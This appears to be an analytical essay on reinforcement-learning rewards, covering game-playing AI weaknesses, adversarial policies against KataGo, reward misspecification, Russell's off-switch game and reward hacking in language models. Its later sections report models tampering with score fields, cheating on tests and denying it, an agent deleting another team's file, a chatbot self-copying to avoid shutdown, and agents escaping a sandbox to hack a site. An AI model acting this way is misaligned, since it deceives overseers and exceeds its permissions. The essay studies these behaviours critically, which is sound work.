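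Four years later, the results are much bigger. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and released 706 significant results at once in October. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. Quanta now publishes a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*.

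Reinforcement learning probably contributed a good deal to these results, since a proof checker can reward a correct proof as easily as the rules of Go can reward a win. People outside the companies would find it hard to measure how much, because the models also learned from centuries of human mathematics. Williams also raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, a broader version of Sokol's worry about games.

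### Chess puzzles

Programs trained by self-play also have weaknesses within the games they play. In 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose composed a chess position in which Black has far stronger pieces, all awkwardly placed. An experienced player can see that White can hold a draw, but strong programs gave Black a clear advantage. Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’*, published in November 2023, reports that AlphaZero solved under 4% of the 53 puzzles of this sort that Tom Zahavy's team at DeepMind gave it. When the team let it start its practice games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, it solved 96%.

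The second figure shows that AlphaZero could learn these positions, but gives little evidence about whether it could handle new ones. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) also reports tests of that, which Quanta left out. After training on some of the Penrose puzzles, the program solved 88% of the others. When it was trained on one Penrose position and tested on a different one, it solved 12%. All these tests used a quick, considerably weaker training set-up, so the 4% isn't AlphaZero's score at full strength.

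Zahavy told Quanta that the program was chasing "weird kinds of intrinsic rewards" it had developed in training. His wording is loose, because AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the game. The paper's plainer explanation is that ordinary self-play almost never reaches such positions, and that solving them can take a long sequence of exact moves that the program seldom tries.

The team's remedy was a diversified AlphaZero with up to ten "players". According to Quanta Magazine, these were separate systems that trained independently. In fact they share one network, which receives an extra input telling it which player to be, and they share a single budget of training games. Every player except the first has a reward that mixes the result of the game with a bonus for variety. For each player, the program keeps a record of where its pieces stand on average and measures the distance *d* to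 the most similar teammate. The bonus is proportional to

1 − (*d*/*d*₀)³

where *d*₀ is the distance the researchers want. At half that distance the factor is 0.875, and the player earns reward for reaching positions its teammate tends to avoid. At *d*₀ the factor is zero and only winning counts. At 1.2 times *d*₀ it is −0.73, which pulls the player back before it becomes different for the sake of it. Like the curiosity reward, this is a reward that the program computes for itself, but the cap stops it from paying out forever.

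The players developed different styles, with different openings and castling habits. To choose between them, the program has each one search and then compares the results. Quanta reports that the new version solved more than half of the Penrose set and twice as many puzzles as the original in a second challenge set. In matches it scored 57% against the original, a lead of 50 Elo points.

Whether the "brainstorming" caused the improvement is less clear. In the full-strength version, choosing among the team's players solved no more of the challenge or Penrose puzzles than the first player did alone, although it helped by 9 percentage points on another set. The first player, which gets no bonus for variety, still beat the original by 30 Elo points. Zahavy and colleagues think this is because it learned from more varied games. If so, much of the benefit came from better training rather than from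 choosing among different players.

### Beating KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that an opponent can bring about an odd position in a normal game from the opening move, without anyone setting it up as in a chess puzzle. Their target was KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict the replies. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won over 97% of games against it at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

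The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. The trick also works on other top Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

Sutskever had told Sokol that in self-play, whenever you discover something, "your opponent immediately uses it against you". But an opponent can use only what it has discovered. A copy of KataGo has the same blind spot as KataGo, so neither ever exploits it in the other. KataGo's training rewarded winning, so the reward was not at fault when it lost.

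Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three ways to repair the weakness:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but a new one beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at a moderate search setting, with a different trick.
- The researchers then alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh adversary still won 81% of games against the final program, with under 5% of its training compute.
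- They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design that handles images in a different way. It fell to the same ring attack.

The third result suggests that the type of network isn't the problem, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. The defences did make attacks harder when KataGo searched more deeply. But the program failed to learn the danger of the ring from a large number of examples, while a person can explain it to a beginner in minutes.

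### The game of Nim

In a 2026 study in the journal *Machine Learning*, Zhou and Riis used Nim to measure what self-play learns, because the best move in every Nim position can be calculated, while Go is too complicated for anyone to know this. Nim players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can always win after leaving heaps whose sizes, written in binary and added without carrying, total zero. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 the total is 9, and removing the whole heap of nine brings it to zero.

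Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on this game. With five heaps, it gave that opening move a probability of 97.9%. Later in the same game, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%, and four million simulations did not find the right one. With seven heaps, the network chose moves almost at random and predicted the winner correctly about half the time. Yet the program's rating against its own earlier versions had risen for much of the training. Zhou and Riis call a program a "champion" if it wins from the usual starting position and an "expert" if it finds the best move in any position that can arise, and ratings measure only whether a program is a champion.

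The failure here seems to come more from the network than from self-play. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a plain table of positions, the five-heap program chose the best move about twice as often. They then changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removes the need for binary sums, and the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. The sums are hard for a network because they depend on whether certain counts are odd or even. One counter more or less can turn a won position into a lost one, so the network can't judge a position by its resemblance to a familiar one. But Zhou and Riis used small networks and at most 100 simulations per move in training, compared with 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero, so a bigger system might manage more heaps before it failed.

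## Unexpected strategies and badly specified rewards, 2018 to 2026

AlphaZero's reward was easy to state because every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. In his 2018 Quanta Magazine article on AlphaZero, Joshua Sokol contrasts this with a self-driving car's objective, which he compares to a carefully worded wish to a genie. The car should deliver its passenger promptly, obey all laws and weigh human life properly in dangerous situations.

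Sokol's example of a badly specified objective is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and withdrew in less than a day. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Sokol that Tay's objective was to engage people, and that it learned that racist insults did this best.

Microsoft gave a different explanation. Two days after Tay's release, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that a group of users had made a coordinated attack on a vulnerability the company had overlooked. Journalists reported that some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words. Neither account describes Tay trying different remarks and keeping the ones that drew the most replies. Microsoft had a reason to blame the users and never published the details of how Tay learned, but the public evidence points more to malicious input than to a badly specified reward.

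Sokol could have used a clearer case, which OpenAI described in a December 2016 post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People play it to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats, without ever finishing. It scored about 20% more than human players on average. This is reward misspecification, in which an agent does very well by its reward function without doing what its designers wanted.

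### Hide-and-seek

In November 2019, Stephen Ornes described a less clear-cut case in Quanta's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. OpenAI had trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and movable walls. Each game lasted 240 moves, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96. Hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse, and neither team got points for touching a box or a ramp.

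Ornes reports six phases, each of which put pressure on the other team to find a reply:

| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Early games | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls |
| About 100 million | Seekers push ramps up to the forts and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders push the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
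| Almost 390 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box around ("box surfing") |
| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes in advance |

The OpenAI team had expected the first four phases and thought training was over after the fourth. Box surfing surprised them.

Ornes's account mostly agrees with OpenAI's post about the experiment, with a few slips. He writes that hiders could lock objects, but both teams could. He also describes the seekers as being penalized at the end of a round, but both teams received opposite rewards on every move after the preparation phase. If the hiders stayed hidden for 100 of those 144 moves and were visible for 44, they would finish with +56 and the seekers with −56. Seekers therefore gained by finding someone early, and hiders still benefited from a fort that held for only half the game.

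OpenAI's researchers are more candid about the simulator in their post. They warn that agents often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways, and they give several examples. Some hiders picked up a box and kept running away with it until the team added a penalty for going too far outside the play area. Others used a fault in how the simulator handled contact to push ramps out of the arena. Seekers found that running a ramp into a wall at the right angle launched them into the air.

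Box surfing has more in common with these tricks than Ornes suggests when he presents it as an inventive use of tools in a setting with realistic physics. It worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet weren't on the ground. A person standing on a box and holding on to it can't drag it across a room that way.

Box surfing exploited a flaw in the simulated world, not in the reward function, since seekers were rewarded for finding hiders and a surfing seeker did find them. It would count as a clever discovery if OpenAI wanted only good play in this particular game. But if OpenAI wanted skills that a robot could use, the trick was worthless, and the hiders spent millions of games learning to defend against something that can't happen in the real world.

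Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes an unexpected discovery made with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by a process modelled on evolution. Five mathematicians used it to find large values of a quantity that measures the complexity of certain sets of permutations, the different orders in which a deck of cards can be arranged. When the number of cards was a power of two, AlphaEvolve's program shrank from about 50 lines to about five, and the mathematicians realised that the sets formed high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked for or expected. The surprise was no reason for suspicion, because the structure was real and the mathematicians could examine it for themselves.

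Wojciech Jaśkowski, who worked at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Ornes that he saw no groundbreaking methods in the hide-and-seek work after the successes in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work aimed to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability to solve new problems on the spot.

OpenAI's own results support Toussaint's doubt. The trained agents did slightly better on many new tasks than agents that had started from scratch. But an agent that had built shelters in hide-and-seek needed a lot more practice to use that skill elsewhere. Ornes mentions these tests and calls their results unclear, but he leaves out the agents' difficulty in reusing their skills. The omission matters because the article's subtitle suggests that the strategies could transfer to the real world.

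The post also compares competition with a form of curiosity reward that gave agents a bonus for reaching states they had seldom visited. Those agents moved objects around without any obvious purpose, and the problem got worse as the researchers included more detail in each state. Competition produced behaviour people could recognise, such as building a shelter, but it took a great deal of computing. Runs that learned from smaller batches of experience never reached the fourth phase in their allotted games.

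### Russell's case against fixed rewards

Two months later, Quanta Magazine published Natalie Wolchover's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, about Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell argues that nobody can write a complete reward function for a machine that acts in the real world, because nobody can list every goal and exception, weight them correctly, or even know what all of them are.

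The weights given to different goals in a reward function can cause trouble by themselves. Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford, told Wolchover that she had often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. Suppose a car loses 1 point for each minute of delay and 1,000 for hitting a person, and that waiting for an object to clear would take five minutes. The car should wait whenever the chance that the object is a person exceeds 0.5%, so it will often stop for bags. With a penalty of only 100, it would drive on at a 4% chance of hitting someone. Neither penalty is acceptable, and changing the number wouldn't give the car better information about the object or account for everything else that passengers and pedestrians care about.

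In Russell's view, a capable machine makes the problem worse because it will pursue the stated goal harder and may resist being switched off. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the mistake to how AI researchers defined intelligence. They took the idea that a person acts intelligently by pursuing their own objectives and applied it to machines, whose objectives someone else has to supply. This does no harm in Go, but he argues that elsewhere a machine should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain about what they are.

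Wolchover summarizes his proposal in three principles. The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It starts out unsure what those preferences are, and it learns about them mainly from what people do.

The third principle relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good actions. The inverse version starts with someone's actions and looks for the reward function behind them. One way to do this is with Bayes' rule:

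*P*(*R* | behaviour) ∝ *P*(behaviour | *R*) × *P*(*R*)

Here *R* is a possible reward function, *P*(*R*) is how likely it seemed beforehand, and *P*(behaviour | *R*) is the probability that someone with that reward function would act as this person did.

Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin taught a robot called Gemini to set a table. When the robot watched someone put a fork to the left of a plate, the demonstration fit two rules: put the fork beside the plate, or put it on that spot on the table. Suppose each rule starts with a probability of 50%. The plate is then moved, and the person again puts the fork beside it. If someone following the plate rule would do this 90% of the time and someone following the spot rule 10% of the time, the probability of the plate rule rises to 90%. Another demonstration like this raises it to nearly 99%.

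Niekum's team also ranked demonstrations from worse to better and had the robot look for reward functions that would explain the ranking. This lets a robot outdo its teachers by inferring what made the better attempts better and going further in that direction.

Inferring people's preferences *R* from their behaviour depends on *P*(behaviour | *R*), a theory of how people act on their preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would infer that the player wanted to lose.

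### The off-switch game

The same issue affects Russell's best-known result, which he and three colleagues published in 2017. In the off-switch game, a robot called Robbie must decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. By its estimate, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. It can book at once, do nothing (worth 0), or ask Harriet, who can let it go ahead or switch it off.

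Suppose every value in the range is equally likely. Booking at once is worth +10 on average. If Robbie asks and Harriet always chooses well, she agrees in the 60% of cases where the room is worth having, for an average gain of 30, and refuses in the rest. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. Since Robbie's only aim is to benefit Harriet and asking is worth more to her than booking at once, it has a reason to let her control the switch.

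Now suppose Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. When she is wrong, she turns down the good rooms and accepts the bad ones, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8 on average. The value of asking becomes

18(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*

This is more than 10 only if *e* is below about 31%. If Harriet errs more often than that, Robbie does better by booking without asking. Wolchover overstates the result when she reports that Robbie will generally prefer to let Harriet decide unless Robbie is completely certain what Harriet would do. Wolchover leaves out the assumption that Harriet knows what is good for her and acts on it.

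The limit also gets stricter as Robbie learns more. If it narrows the range to between −10 and +30, the average is still +10, but asking is now worth 11.25 − 12.5*e*, so Harriet has to be wrong less than 10% of the time. If it decides that the room is worth at least +5, asking adds nothing even if Harriet is never wrong. This is a problem when Robbie is mistaken. If the room is really worth −30, a value Robbie has ruled out, Harriet needs the off switch, but Robbie sees no benefit in letting her use it. Russell states the result more carefully than Wolchover does. He says that an uncertain robot has a "nonnegative incentive" to let people switch it off, which means the incentive can be zero.

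Russell accepts that people are irrational and replies that machines must model how people really make decisions. For example, Harriet might misjudge every room worth between −10 and +10 but be right about all the others. She would then be wrong 20% of the time, yet asking her would still be worth 17. If the same share of mistakes fell at random, asking would be worth 12.8. So a robot that knew Harriet's errors were mostly small would have good reason to keep deferring to her.

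The weak point in this reply is that the robot has to learn about Harriet's mistakes and her preferences from the same behaviour. An odd choice could reflect a mistake or an unusual preference, and observing more odd choices won't necessarily show which. The off-switch result is a good argument for building in uncertainty, but it doesn't guarantee that a machine will stay under control.

Russell also points out that a machine usually affects many people, some of whom want to hurt others. He adds that preferences change, so it isn't obvious whether a machine should serve the person someone is now or the person they will be in ten years. A machine could even make its job easier by changing what people want.

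### The YouTube example

Wolchover's main example of that last danger is YouTube. She writes that its recommendation algorithm, designed to maximise viewing time, seemed to do so by offering ever more extreme videos, and that research suggested it was helping to radicalise people.

Later studies give this only limited support. In 2023 Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues published a study of 1,181 Americans who had let the researchers record their browsing in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on measures of racial and gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe to these channels rarely saw recommendations for them. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts that copied real users' viewing histories and then followed the recommendations.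 On average these accounts ended up with less partisan videos than the users had chosen.

YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, so a study of browsing in 2020 can't show what happened before the change. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues also found in 2023 that accounts trained on right-wing videos got more and more recommendations of the same kind. Viewing time is still a poor measure of what is good for viewers. But the stronger claim, that the algorithm was turning ordinary viewers into extremists, was much less certain than Wolchover made it sound.

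### Rewards for language models

Language models have since become the main place where people study bad rewards. The reward model for a chatbot usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of someone preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of one point means that 73% of people should prefer A. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, since the reward comes from human behaviour. But the usual next step is to train the language model to get the highest score it can, as though the reward model were simply correct. That is the fixed objective Russell warned about, even though people's choices produced it.

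The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), called training on automatically checked answers, as in mathematics and programming, the major new stage of 2025. It supplemented training on human feedback, which reasoning models still use a lot, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some developers also have a second language model grade answers against written principles.

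All of these are stand-ins for what people want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of unit tests, short automatic checks that programmers run on their code. Passing the tests is a stand-in for working code, but a program that is supposed to sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three right answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores highly in a way its designers neither expected nor wanted.

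IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models trained in four flawed settings learned to exploit the flaw in each one without being told to cheat. In one setting, they altered the field that held their score instead of solving the task.

Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably work. MIRI reproduces a 2025 test by the evaluator METR in which reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts with the original instructions. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods the designer probably intended. The figures are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 attempts per wording. The increase may therefore be due to chance, but an instruction that worked well would have produced a clear drop.

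Some bad rewards produce odd behavior rather than cheating. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why several of its models kept bringing up goblins and other creatures. Training had taught one model to mention them, and the company then used that model's answers to train other models.

A harder problem is that a reward can respond only to what somebody or something detects. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, although the first sounds sensible and the second dangerous. The essay's wider complaint is that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend a few paragraphs on choosing a reward and the rest on maximising it.

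In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. This fits the worry that penalties for getting caught teach models to hide their cheating, though the tests alone can't show that training caused the denials.

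In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published the newest comparison of developers' agents, covering 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The low rates are consistent with the British result, since these models still cheat occasionally. They also show that developers can greatly reduce the problem, at least where an evaluator knows what to look for.

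### Quanta's articles in 2026

Between late March and late June 2026, the hide-and-seek article moved from the first page of Quanta's reinforcement learning tag to the second, so the tag appears to have gained an article. The most likely candidates are two April articles, the one on AI in mathematics and *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Neither is about designing rewards, but the latter, an essay, discusses the fear behind the off-switch game.

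The essay begins with stories about chatbots that lie or resist being replaced, and compares them with the transcripts. In one famous case, Geoffrey Hinton told an audience that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. The researchers had told it to pursue its goal at all costs, and had supplied text explaining how it might copy itself. Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called this an old argument with a false assumption, because someone fetching you a coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, added that a machine couldn't care about surviving unless it had something like a living body that it had to keep going.

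These are fair objections to the claim that chatbots have a will to live. They have less force against Russell, whose argument depends only on a capable machine and a badly stated goal. The essayist sees no reason to fear that AIs will trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell them to. But people give agents goals all the time, and an agent can do damage while pursuing one without caring whether it survives. In July 2026, three months after the essay, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.
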